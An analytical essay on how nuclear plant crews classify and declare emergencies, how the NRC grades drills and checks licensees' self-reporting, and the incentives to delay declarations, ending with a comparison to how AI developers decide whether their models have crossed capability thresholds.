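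The public record contains a serious discrepancy about whether the operators declared an Alert. Bellamy's quarterly report, dated 7 November, says that they declared "an Unusual Event and Alert" and ended both when the water level recovered. Three days earlier, the NRC had sent AmerGen a preliminary finding for failing to declare that Alert. The enforcement letter and the news release are more likely to be right, because they are later and deal specifically with the classification, and because Bellamy's report left the findings on the event to a separate follow-up report. But someone who read only the quarterly report would have thought that the licensee had declared the correct class.

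This was Oyster Creek's second White finding in emergency preparedness within four quarters. The NRC had earlier found that the plant was too slow to correct a wrong EAL threshold for declaring a Site Area Emergency or General Emergency, whereas this time the crew had misused the EAL chart. Together, the two findings moved the plant into the NRC's Degraded Cornerstone category, which brings closer scrutiny. The agency planned a supplemental inspection of AmerGen's corrective actions, but its enforcement letter did not impose a fine.

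## How drills test classification, and who grades them

Real emergencies are rare, so most of the evidence about how well crews classify them comes from simulations like the one NRC inspectors watched at Oyster Creek three days before the sea grass event. The licensee usually writes the script, runs the drill and grades its own staff, and the NRC mostly checks the grading.

### The exercise every two years

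Every two years, each plant holds a large exercise with NRC inspectors watching. The crew works in a simulator, a copy of the control room whose instruments respond to an imaginary accident. Other employees open the technical support centre and the emergency operations facility. The licensee notifies the state and county, or has its own staff play those authorities over the telephone. FEMA evaluates the state and local response.

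Licensee employees called controllers run the scenario and give the players information. *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the NRC's procedure for inspecting these exercises, states that players should receive only information they have earned, such as a radiation reading after someone has gone to take it. Inspectors watch for controllers who prompt the players, because prompting can cause a correct classification to be counted as failed. Inspectors also avoid lingering near people about to make a decision, because their presence could reveal the next event.

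The NRC can seek a repeat exercise if the first one did not show that staff had kept their key skills. An exercise may not show this if the licensee reused much of a recent practice scenario with the same people, because a crew that remembers the scenario can declare a General Emergency at the right moment without diagnosing anything.

The NRC budgets 80 to 85 inspection hours for each exercise. Exercises take place every two years, so this averages about two thirds of the 63 hours a year that NRC staff proposed for all emergency-preparedness inspection at a typical site.

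Even in a well-run exercise, everyone in the simulator knows that an emergency is coming, whereas most alarms in a real control room don't lead to one. Exercises are therefore probably a better test of whether a crew can pick the right emergency class than of whether it will notice an emergency at all.

### Smaller drills and operator tests

Licensees run many more drills than the one the NRC attends in full. When the NRC designed its scoring system, it assumed that a plant with one reactor would hold seven full-scale drills in two years, and that each of six shift crews would practise classification and notification in simulator training twice a year. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) estimates that these drills and training sessions would produce about 60 scored tasks a year, including about 25 classifications.

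The NRC also tests operators before it licenses them. *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (Scheetz, Buchanan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the NRC examines applicants for reactor operator and senior reactor operator licences. Shift managers hold the senior licence. Licensed operators have to requalify periodically, and the plant's licensee gives most of those tests.

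Licensed operators have had trouble classifying emergencies before. The NRC's *Information Notices* for 1989 include number 89-72, "Failure of Licensed Senior Operators to Classify Emergency Events Properly", dated 24 October. Senior operators are the people who make the decision, but the title doesn't show how often they got it wrong. In May of that year, the NRC had also issued a notice on keeping exercise scenarios confidential.

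In a 1990 notice about operator training in general, the NRC rated 10 of 79 requalification programmes unsatisfactory. Several crews communicated poorly in the simulator. At the Brunswick plant, operators failed to keep their supervisors informed of the water level in the reactor vessel, and crews struggled to keep it in the required range. A shift manager who doesn't know the water level can easily choose the wrong emergency class, although the notice gives no count of such errors.

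The NRC gave requalification examinations itself from 1987 to 1993, then stopped doing so routinely. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-24* (1995), operators had improved significantly and NRC examiners were largely repeating the licensees' work. The agency accepted the licensees' testing as long as it remained confident that operators were staying competent.

### One score for three tasks

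Each licensee reports a drill and exercise performance indicator to the NRC every quarter. The indicator combines classifications, notifications and recommendations for protecting the public:

$$
\text{Indicator} = \frac{\text{tasks performed accurately and on time}}{\text{all opportunities to perform those tasks}} \times 100
$$

Both numbers cover the previous eight quarters and include real events as well as drills and exercises. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) and the NRC together wrote NEI 99-02, the industry's guideline for calculating the indicator. NEI's *Counting of DEP Opportunities from an Actual Emergency* (2019) quotes the guideline's rule that licensees must count at least their real declarations and their evaluated exercises. NEI wanted to add guidance for declarations that a licensee later retracts.

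A score of 90% or more is Green, 70% to just under 90% is White, and below 70% is Yellow. The NRC set no Red threshold because it thought inspectors, not voluntary statistics, should identify performance that bad.

These thresholds appear to remain in force. They are in the edition of the NRC's technical basis that took effect on 1 January 2025, and the NRC's *Performance Indicator Guidance* calls for Revision 8 of NEI 99-02 from the same date. The inspection manual's *Table of Contents* (NRC, 2026), issued in late August, still lists the December 2024 edition of the chapter on indicators. The thresholds could change, because NRC staff began their review of reactor oversight under Executive Order 14300 with the performance indicators.

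A combined score can hide a serious problem with one task. Suppose a plant has these results over eight quarters:

| Task | Opportunities | Accurate and on time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Notification | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Protective recommendation | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| All three | 100 | 90 | 90% |

In the example, the plant is rated Green even though its crews got a quarter of their classifications wrong. This assumes a crew can pick the wrong class and still get credit for reporting that class promptly and correctly.

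The numbers are close to what the NRC expected at an ordinary plant. At 60 opportunities a year, a plant would have about 120 over eight quarters, including about 50 classifications. Its crews could get 12 of those 50 wrong and still score 90% if they made no other errors.

The NRC originally planned three separate indicators. It merged them because it thought a plant would have too few opportunities to support three scores, and because all three tasks depend on the same training, procedures and equipment. The first reason is sound for protective recommendations, which crews make only about five times a year, but weaker for classification. If crews classified correctly 96% of the time and their errors were independent, they would make about two errors in 50 attempts and would almost never make twelve. The NRC could keep the combined score and publish the classification rate beside it.

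The NRC tells inspectors to look for failures and bad trends in the indicator data before they decide what to watch at an exercise. If a known weakness recurs, they should consider the relevant components of the indicator as well as the overall figure. But the colour depends only on the overall figure, so a plant that classifies emergencies poorly can stay Green until an inspector looks further.

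In a proposal on notification forms, NEI (2018) argued that some entries are less important because state and local officials do not need them to decide how to protect the public. That is reasonable for judging a notification, but grading notifications more leniently would also allow more classifications to fail without lowering the combined score.

### Where the 90% threshold comes from

The NRC based the 90% threshold on a rough estimate of past performance. It took inspection reports on exercises from 1994 to 1997, assumed that each exercise gave a crew ten opportunities, and counted a task as a success unless inspectors had reported a significant problem with it. This gave 51 failures in 1,410 opportunities, a success rate of about 96%. The true rate was lower if inspectors missed any errors.

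To measure normal variation, the NRC then took the square root of the success rate and called the result, 9.7 percentage points, the standard deviation. The calculation is invalid because the result depends on whether the rate is written as 96 or 0.96, and the NRC conceded that it might not be mathematically rigorous. The NRC subtracted 9.7 points from 96% to get about 87%, which it rounded up to 90%. For the Yellow threshold, it subtracted three times as much to get 67%, which it rounded up to 70%. A group of experts from the NRC, the states and industry agreed that 90% was a suitably high standard.

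For a plant with 120 independent opportunities and a true success rate of 96%, the standard deviation of the score would be a little under two percentage points. It would rarely score below 92% by chance, so the 90% threshold is more lenient than the NRC's calculation implies. But errors cluster, because a confused crew may make several in one drill, and this widens the normal range somewhat.

The NRC also compared the indicator with its existing view of 70 plants, and the two generally matched on which plants were getting worse at emergency preparedness. This is only modest support for the indicator, because its data came from NRC inspection reports, which probably also shaped the existing view.

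A licensee can raise its score by holding more drills. A plant with 85 successes in 100 opportunities is White at 85%. If its crews succeed at the next 50, it has 135 successes in 150 and returns to Green at exactly 90%. The NRC considered limiting how many opportunities a licensee could count but decided against it, because it wants plants that are doing badly to practice more. This makes sense if the new drills are as hard as the old ones, but easy drills would raise the score just as quickly without teaching the crews much.

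The NRC was more worried that a licensee might coach one good team through repeated "dress rehearsals" and score only the final performance. So it added a second indicator, which measures the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the previous eight quarters. This indicator turns White below 80% and Yellow below 60%. Participation counts only if the licensee also includes the team's results in the performance score, so it can't easily use its best team for one indicator and everyone else for the other.

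### The critique rule

After a drill or exercise, the licensee holds a critique, a formal assessment of how its staff performed. If the crew did something that would have prevented it from carrying out the emergency plan effectively in a real event, the NRC calls this a weakness. A weakness that the licensee identifies in its critique is not a performance deficiency, the NRC's term for a failing that can become an inspection finding. If the licensee misses the weakness or does not correct it in time, that failure is a performance deficiency.

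Suppose a crew in the exercise held every two years takes 22 minutes to declare a Site Area Emergency and has no good reason for the delay. The NRC has no deficiency to pursue if the licensee's evaluators record the declaration as late and arrange more training, but it can pursue the faulty critique if they record the declaration as on time.

The NRC forbids inspectors to share any weakness they have seen until the licensee has finished its critique, including review by senior managers, even if the licensee's draft already agrees with them. If an inspector mentioned the late declaration earlier, the licensee could add it to the critique and appear better at finding its own mistakes than it is. Inspectors may offer general observations about how other licensees have handled similar scenarios, which could occasionally give the licensee a hint.

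The rule gives licensees a good reason to admit mistakes that an inspector may have seen, and it lets them write difficult scenarios. If every error in an exercise could become a finding, licensees would have reason to write easy scenarios and generous critiques, and crews would learn less.

But admitting an error still hurts the licensee, because the late declaration counts as a failure in the performance indicator. One more failure matters little for a plant at 97%, but it gives a plant at exactly 90% a White indicator and more attention from the NRC. The pressure to give a crew the benefit of the doubt is therefore strongest at low-scoring plants, which most need a strict critique.

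At such a plant, a poor critique may bring a smaller penalty than an honest one. The NRC grades a faulty critique under its planning standard for drills and exercises. In the staff proposal that Commissioner Crowell summarized, findings could rise above Green under only six standards, and that standard is not among them. If the current procedure follows the proposal throughout, a licensee on the threshold would risk a Green finding by overlooking the error and a White indicator by recording it. A licensee that deliberately falsified the record would face the NRC's separate enforcement process, so the greater danger is probably that managers persuade themselves to pass a borderline case.

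The exemption also covers only staff performance. If an exercise exposes a faulty procedure or piece of equipment, the NRC treats the fault as a performance deficiency even when the licensee finds it. A licensee therefore has some reason to blame the crew for an error that a bad procedure caused. Crew errors and procedural faults can be hard to tell apart. *Emergency Detection and Classification*, a 2005 NRC inspection procedure, advises that crews are less likely to misclassify an event if they do not have to search a long list of similar events that belong to different classes. If a crew picks the wrong line from such a list, retraining the crew may not fix the underlying problem.

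Finally, the rule depends on someone else being able to see the error. No inspector is present at most drills, and even at the exercise held every two years, an inspector may share the evaluators' mistaken view of which class was right.

### How the NRC checks the grades

Licensees report their indicator data voluntarily. When the NRC set out this arrangement, it expected the data to make its assessments more objective. It also planned to inspect less in return, which it expected would reduce the burden on licensees. *Reactor Safety* (2026), the NRC's general procedure for this area, says the agency judges emergency preparedness using both the indicators and its own inspections. An inflated score could therefore affect the NRC's view of a plant as well as the licensee's.

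At the exercise held every two years, inspectors compare the licensee's scores for classification, notification and recommendations with their own observations and the completed forms. They discuss any discrepancy with the licensee's managers. If an inspector thinks the licensee's critique has missed a weakness, the team first checks the facts, since someone in another room may have caught and corrected the error.

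NRC inspectors also review weaknesses from earlier drills, audits and exercises to see whether the licensee's corrections worked. The NRC does not treat one recurrence of a weakness as proof that a correction failed, or one success by a well-drilled team as proof that it worked.

The NRC checks smaller drills less thoroughly. Since the March 2026 revision, resident inspectors have no longer used the NRC's *Performance Indicator Verification* (2025) as a separate procedure for checking licensees' statistics. They observe three emergency-preparedness activities every two years, a small sample compared with the roughly 50 classifications in a plant's score.

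The NRC also issued a new edition of the exercise procedure, effective 1 July 2026. It added the budget of hours, a list of documents to request from the licensee and more guidance on reviewing corrective actions. It also reinforced the requirement for qualified inspectors. If the person watching the simulator control room is not fully qualified in emergency preparedness, a regional branch chief now has to document approval of the assignment. None of the changes the NRC lists alters the critique rule.

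Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that the NRC does not report every performance deficiency as an inspection finding. Outsiders may therefore never hear of a minor failure in a critique.

The NRC can use its procedure *Discrepant or Unreported Performance Indicator Data* (2026) when a licensee stops reporting properly, when its data contain major or repeated discrepancies, or when the NRC no longer trusts the licensee's ability to collect them. Inspectors then obtain the missing data and use inspections to judge the licensee's performance until the NRC has reliable figures again.

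## Why an operator might not declare, and what pushes the other way

A crew in a drill has little to lose by declaring an emergency. In a real event, a declaration has downsides for the licensee and can have them for the shift manager too. They would avoid some of these downsides if the crew said nothing and nobody found out.

### What a declaration costs

A declaration alarms people who live near the plant, and at the higher emergency classes it can empty schools. If there turns out to be no emergency, the licensee has needlessly disrupted many lives.

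Reporters may also pick up the story. An Unusual Event probably leads to no more than a day of awkward telephone calls for most licensees, but longer attention does more damage. In the 1990s the NRC kept a Watch List of plants whose safety performance was declining. In a 1997 report, parts of which Lochbaum reproduces in *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?* (2013), GAO noted that being on the list brought significant public attention and could bring extra inspections. Investors probably care more about what broke and how long the reactor will be out of service than about which emergency class the shift manager chose.

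The NRC may send a team to follow up. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) counted 14 special inspections that the agency reported on in 2010, and its report *The NRC and Nuclear Power Plant Safety in 2011* (2012) counts 15 for the next year. About a hundred reactors were running, so these inspections were uncommon but not rare. One of the 2010 inspections concerned the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, where the licensee declared an emergency but was late in staffing its response teams. The declaration gave the NRC a chance to see that weakness.

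The NRC bills licensees by the hour for inspections of their own plants, at a little over $300 an hour in recent years. A 200-hour follow-up would cost about $60,000, plus the time plant staff spend finding documents and answering questions.

Lost output is much more expensive. At an assumed price of $40 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut down. But the crew or the protection system shuts the reactor down because of the plant's condition, whether or not anyone declares an emergency. The declaration adds to the loss only if the attention that follows delays the restart.

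The shift manager has a more personal reason to hesitate. A manager who declares a Site Area Emergency at three in the morning because of a faulty gauge wakes the company's executives and the governor's staff, and then has to explain the mistake to them. A day's lost output barely affects the manager's salary, so the fear of being publicly wrong may influence the decision more than the company's money does.

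### Three causes of a missed declaration

In a case of concealment, the emergency director knows that the plant has exceeded an emergency action level (EAL) and deliberately says nothing. In a case of reluctance, the director suspects that an EAL applies but waits for one more reading, or for the repair team to finish. In an honest misreading, the director does not realize that the plant is in an emergency.

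The right remedy depends on why the operator failed to declare. A heavy penalty may deter concealment, but it can't help a crew that has misunderstood its instruments and needs better training or a clearer chart.

Most of the documented cases look like honest misreadings. In one example from the NRC's grading procedure, a crew misread a technical specification and declared nothing because it did not know it had missed the deadline. The NRC also warned licensees in 1989 that senior operators were misclassifying events. Crews make mistakes even in exercises, where they gain nothing by hiding an emergency.

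The shift manager's error during the sea grass event at Oyster Creek is harder to explain. The shift manager was probably not trying to hide the event, because declaring an Unusual Event after the water level had recovered drew attention to the previous hour. AmerGen's account of the error fits either a misunderstanding or a reluctance to act on numbers the shift manager knew.

Concealment is probably more common than the record shows, because successful concealment leaves no case to study. Reluctance may be too, since a director who hesitated has a strong incentive to blame the delay on a misunderstanding. Honest misreading is therefore the best-documented cause, but nobody can tell from these cases how rare concealment is.

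### A simple model

Suppose the licensee knows that it should declare and is weighing whether to do so. Let $C$ be the cost of declaring, $q$ the chance that someone discovers the silence, $S$ the licensee's loss if that happens, and $H$ the licensee's own expected loss from a delayed response. A licensee that cared only about its own costs would declare if

$$
C < qS + H
$$

The right-hand side is the expected cost of silence. Take $C = 2$, $S = 10$ and $H = 0.5$, in any unit of money. The licensee is indifferent when

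$$
q = \frac{C - H}{S} = \frac{2 - 0.5}{10} = 0.15
$$

It declares if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 15%. The break-even chance moves a good deal when the other numbers change:

| Case | C | S | H | Break-even chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 10 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Declaring costs twice as much | 4 | 10 | 0.5 | 35% |
| The loss on discovery is half as large | 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 30% |
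| Delay does not hurt the licensee | 2 | 10 | 0 | 20% |
| Delay costs the licensee as much as declaring | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0% |

In a severe accident, $H$ is large because the licensee needs outside help to save its reactor and protect its staff. Other people would also almost certainly discover the accident, since they can measure a release. The temptation to stay silent should therefore be strongest in small events that the crew expects to fix. The penalty is lightest for these events, because a missed Unusual Event is only a Green finding.

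$H$ does not include losses to people who live near the plant. Suppose a delay would cost them 30, and the chance of discovery is 10%. The licensee would say nothing, because silence would cost it an expected 1.5 and declaring would cost it 2. Counting everyone's losses, the delay would cost 30.5. The NRC can narrow the gap between 1.5 and 30.5 by making discovery more likely or its consequences for the licensee more severe.

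A crew has less reason to declare when it is unsure whether the plant has exceeded an EAL. Assume that silence costs nothing if the plant has not exceeded one. If the crew thinks there is only a 50% chance that it has, the expected cost of silence halves and the break-even chance of discovery rises from 15% to 35%. If the crew puts the chance at 10%, the expected cost of silence is 1.05 even when discovery is certain. That is still less than the cost of declaring, so no feasible $q$ is high enough to favor declaring.

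Penalties are therefore a weak remedy for reluctance to declare. Rules that tell the crew how to settle a doubt work better. For example, the crew has a thirty-minute limit for checking a single fire alarm, so the shift manager doesn't have to judge when to stop checking.

Nobody in a control room does this calculation during a fire, and what the shift manager stands to lose differs from what the company does. The model is more useful to managers deciding in advance how much to spend on training, or how to treat a shift manager who raises a false alarm.

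### Kaplow and Shavell on self-reporting

Economists have studied a similar choice, in which someone who has broken a rule can report it or hope to escape notice. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) examines how an authority should treat people who report themselves.

In their basic model, the authority examines a random share $p$ of the population and imposes a sanction $s$ on anyone who has committed a harmful act. An offender who says nothing expects to pay $ps$. The authority then offers a certain sanction $r$ to those who report themselves, and does not examine them. Offenders report if

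$$
r \le ps
$$

With $p = 20\%$ and $s = 10$, they report if they lose no more than 2 by doing so. This is the same comparison as in the model above, with $H$ set to zero.

If the authority sets $r$ at exactly 2, the harmful act is no cheaper than before, so the same people commit it, but the authority has fewer people to examine. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms offend. Without self-reporting, the authority examines 20% of all the firms, or 200. Once the offenders report, it examines 20% of the other 900, or 180, and deters offences just as well. Kaplow and Shavell show that, in this model, the best scheme with self-reporting always beats the best scheme without it. The advantage remains when examiners make mistakes or offenders dislike risk, but it can disappear if processing the reports costs too much.

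They give three reasons why people still don't report themselves. The penalty reduction for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the risk or the penalty, or not realize what they have done, as when a firm doesn't know that a chemical it uses is regulated. And some know that the authority is unlikely to catch them. A crew that misreads its instruments is like the firm that doesn't know about its chemical, and a licensee that conceals an emergency is like the people who don't expect to be caught.

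Unlike a confessed violation, an emergency is not in itself an offence. A fire in a cabinet may be nobody's fault, and the licensee breaks the rule only if it fails to declare. The NRC therefore has no sanction for the fire that it can offer to reduce in return for a declaration. Most of $C$ comes from people the agency doesn't control, such as reporters and worried residents. The NRC can keep $C$ slightly lower by not punishing a shift manager's reasonable mistake, but otherwise it has to influence $q$ and $S$.

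Declaring an emergency also doesn't spare an operator from examination, because the NRC reviews whether the operator chose the right class. The NRC therefore doesn't get the reduction in inspection effort that makes self-reporting attractive in the theory, but it does get early warning. Kaplow and Shavell mention this benefit only in a footnote, about how reporting a toxic spill quickly can limit the damage, though early warning is the main purpose of reporting a nuclear emergency.

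Their theory fits much better when a licensee reads its logs the next morning and realizes that it should have declared an emergency. It then has a violation to report and can still hope that the resident inspector won't notice. A licensee that expects the same penalty whether it reports the violation or is caught has little reason to report it. In 2013 GAO reported that the NRC's oversight gives plant managers incentives to identify safety concerns, report them and correct them promptly, which is broadly what the theory recommends.

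However, *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), a discussion paper on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), concludes that self-reporting reduces the cost of inspections but can't replace them, because firms report only while they face a credible threat of discovery.

### What inspections and disclosures have shown

The chance of discovery is hard to measure because an inspection report lists only what the inspector found. A short list may mean that the plant is well run or that the inspector missed things. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than a thousand NRC inspections to model how often violations occurred in each inspection period, allowing for violations that inspectors missed and for those that persisted from one inspection to the next.

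Feinstein used the models to study whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences at the plants, and how detection rates varied among inspectors. Because the rates varied, a licensee's chance of escaping notice depends partly on which inspector it has. His data covered violations of all kinds and are almost four decades old, so they don't provide a value of $q$ for a missed declaration today.

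Most other evidence comes from the EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995. The EPA drops the punitive part of a fine if a firm finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it within 60. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compares about 3,400 violations disclosed under the policy with those the EPA itself found between 1994 and 1999.

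Reporting and record-keeping failures made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17.0% of those the EPA found. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed 511 failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. The fines the EPA would normally have imposed also suggested that the disclosed violations were less serious.

Part of this gap comes from the policy itself, which excludes violations that caused or may cause serious harm, and three very large cases account for 1,493 of the disclosed violations. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that firms confess to small things and keep quiet about large ones. It is still a reason not to judge a licensee's candour by how many events it reports, because a licensee that promptly declares every small fire may still hesitate over a General Emergency.

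Regulators can influence how much firms disclose. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. *Should you turn yourself in?* (Stafford, 2007) reports a similar pattern for hazardous waste, where frequently inspected facilities disclosed more. Not every analysis of the policy has found this effect, but the model predicts it when $q$ rises.

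Disclosure might also reveal which firms deserve trust. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) studied facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, using inspection records from 1991 to 2003. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations of environmental law between 1997 and 2003. Among those with clean records, accidental releases of toxic chemicals fell after disclosure, and so did regulators' inspections. The paper found no such evidence for facilities with poor records.

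Stafford found nearly the opposite, that disclosure reduced later inspections more for facilities with poor records. The two analyses covered different laws and periods, so both may be right. Regulators also disagreed about what a disclosure meant. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that a disclosure would make her less suspicious of a firm, while another said that a facility with one mistake was probably making others.

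Nuclear licensees have less to gain from this kind of trust. Baseline inspections continue regardless of a plant's record, so a licensee can't reduce scrutiny much by reporting small events.

The size of the penalty also matters. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that a fine for water pollution reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant. Sanctions other than fines had no detectable effect.

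That last result is awkward for the NRC, which gave AmerGen a White finding for Oyster Creek and no fine. But a White finding can bring more inspections, which the licensee pays for. Fines used to be more common. *Nation's Nuclear Power Plants Average a Fine a Week in Safety Penalties* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that plants had paid $18.5 million since 1987, with single fines of up to $1.25 million. Plants received more than one fine a week, so the average fine was well under $100,000, which is small compared with the value of one day's lost output.

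### What pushes a licensee to declare

Written thresholds make a failure to declare harder to defend. If a chart written in advance classifies a reading below 0.94 pounds per square inch as an Unusual Event, a licensee cannot easily argue afterwards that the event did not seem serious. Thresholds help less when an EAL depends on a forecast, because a director who expected the generators to restart soon can say that the expectation was reasonable.

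A control room also has many witnesses. Operators, engineers, fire brigade members and security officers may all know that something went wrong. Suppose 20 people know about a missed declaration and each has only a 2% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

$$
1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%
$$

This is more than double the 15% break-even chance in the starting case, even without counting what inspectors might find in the logs. But colleagues rarely decide independently. If they all fear the same manager, or all think the event was trivial, 20 witnesses may be little more likely than one to produce a report.

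The NRC therefore protects employees who report. Under 10 CFR 50.7, a licensee or its contractor may not dismiss or otherwise punish an employee for raising a safety concern with the company or the NRC, or for refusing to take part in a violation. The NRC can fine the employer or act against its licence. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask the Department of Labor for reinstatement and back pay.

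These remedies come after the employee has been harmed, and the employee may wait months for a result. Employees have still been an important source of information. The Los Angeles Times credits them and inspectors with exposing many of the violations behind the fines. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that firms worry about such leaks, because investigating a problem creates documents that an unhappy employee can pass to a regulator.

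10 CFR 50.5 lets the NRC act against individuals as well as companies. The rule forbids deliberate misconduct that puts the licensee in violation, and giving the NRC or the licensee information one knows to be materially incomplete or inaccurate. The NRC can bar a person from licensed work, and wilful violations can lead to prosecution. A shift manager who knowingly suppresses a declaration to please an executive therefore risks their own career for the company's benefit.

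The rule gives a shift manager a strong reason not to conceal an emergency, but because it covers only "deliberate" acts, it doesn't apply to an honest misreading. If a manager was reluctant to declare, the rule applies only if someone can show what the manager knew. This limit is sensible, since a shift manager who could lose a licence for any error in choosing the emergency class would have one more thing to worry about during an accident.

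When the licensee does report, 10 CFR 50.9 also requires the information it gives the NRC to be complete and accurate in all material respects. The rule applies to the company even when nobody meant to mislead, so a licensee can't avoid it by keeping the person who makes the call poorly informed.

Other licensees push in the same direction. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to evaluate each plant. A serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every reactor in the country, so each company has a strong interest in whether the others run their plants properly. INPO's evaluators also come from the industry and can recognise a weak explanation.

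There is little evidence that this pressure affects declarations. One reader of a blog by Devanney, who argues that effective regulation does not require a government regulator, recalled that staff at his plant would "bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when they thought that was justified. This is weak evidence because it is a single anecdote and concerns inspections rather than declarations. INPO also keeps its evaluations confidential, so outsiders can't see whether it criticizes slow declarations.

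### Whether to trust the licensee's classification

Critics can point out that licensees have a poor record of finding their own faults. The Union of Concerned Scientists (1998) followed 10 plants from November 1996 to January 1998. The plants' internal auditors, required by federal law as part of quality assurance, found none of the more than 200 problems reported in a year. Workers and NRC inspectors found some, and others were discovered only when equipment broke.

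The critics also doubt that the NRC makes up for this. In the 1997 report that Lochbaum reproduces, GAO examined the Salem, Millstone and Cooper plants and found that the agency had relied heavily on licensees' promises to fix long-standing problems. The agency forced the licensees to act only after they had shut the plants down themselves. At Millstone, an NRC team found that the licensee had marked corrective actions as closed before completing them.

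*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". It also cites a 1993 Inspector General report in which inspectors said they were dissuaded from finding violations. If inspectors hold back, $q$ is lower than one would estimate from the number of inspectors.

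Most of this evidence predates the Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000 partly to correct such failings. Lochbaum, who ran the Union of Concerned Scientists' nuclear safety work, argued in 2013 that little had changed. He counted 47 reactors that were moving to new fire protection rules and, in his view, complied with neither the old rules nor the new ones. But the NRC wasn't always lenient. His paper also describes the agency refusing Duke a two-year extension on those rules because it judged the added risk too high.

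The Union of Concerned Scientists has since opposed giving licensees more of the NRC's work. Its *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* argues against replacing the agency's engineering inspections with industry self-assessments. In another commentary, the group points out that when an NRC inspector finds a problem, all the licensee's own safeguards must already have missed it.

Defenders of self-classification can reply that most of these failures were slow and hidden. A licensee can put off repairing a worn valve for years without anyone outside noticing. An emergency happens in front of a whole shift, sets off alarms, leaves automatic records and often triggers a separate report to the NRC. It also threatens the licensee's own reactor, so the company has much more reason to ask for help than to admit a backlog of repairs.

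They can also cite the critics' own research. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* praises plant owners who looked beyond a single fault to find and correct related ones, and names Oconee, Oyster Creek and Surry as the best performers in its sample. This is fair evidence that some licensees police themselves well. But seven years later, a crew at Oyster Creek failed to declare an Alert that its own chart called for, so a good general record doesn't guarantee a correct classification.

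Defenders' most practical argument for letting the licensee declare is that every alternative would also depend on the licensee for the facts. If the NRC chose the emergency class, a licensee willing to hide an emergency could mislead the agency just as easily.

The defenders have the stronger case on serious accidents, which a licensee could hardly hide and would endanger itself by trying to, but the critics have the stronger one on brief events at the lower end of the scale and on the preparations behind a declaration, such as thresholds that nobody has checked. A fault in either of those areas can go unnoticed for months, and the licensee loses little in the meantime.

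The NRC could test the disputed part directly by choosing past nights at random, comparing the plants' automatic records with their EALs, and counting the emergencies that nobody declared. Even a small sample would give a better estimate of how often licensees miss a declaration than the cases people happen to discover.

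## How AI developers declare threshold crossings today

Companies that develop advanced AI models also classify their own products. Each writes a policy describing the capabilities that would require it to take stronger precautions. A threshold crossing occurs when a model reaches one of these capability levels, and the developer decides whether that has happened. Most of what outsiders know about a crossing comes from the developer's announcement.

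### Who decides at each company

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at Critical could create a new one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

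Before OpenAI deploys a model, its staff test the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for more research. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

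The framework doesn't set a number of days for any of these steps, but OpenAI must finish the assessment before it deploys the model. It publishes results for major deployments. Employees can ask for a summary of the tests and the group's recommendation. Outside organizations test the model if OpenAI thinks deeper testing is warranted, but only "when available and feasible".

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to the public. The first review should catch a crossing earlier than a single review before release would. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether the group sees all of them.

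Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decided together whether a model had crossed a threshold. They had to share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports on all its models alongside the system card, which describes the tests of a new model.

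Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, staff run early-warning tests for "critical capability levels". The company sets each test's alert threshold low enough to give notice before a model reaches the level. When a model sets off an alert, internal councils review the response plan. The company says it aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it sets no deadline for doing so.

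At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the developer. At OpenAI, the person who makes the final decision is also responsible for the release schedule.

### What counts as evidence

A threshold describes a capability in words, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so developers test for likely signs of it. OpenAI sets a score in advance for each automated test. A model that reaches the score may have crossed the threshold, so experts examine it more closely, for example by trying to use it as an attacker would. The final determination is a judgement based on all the evidence.

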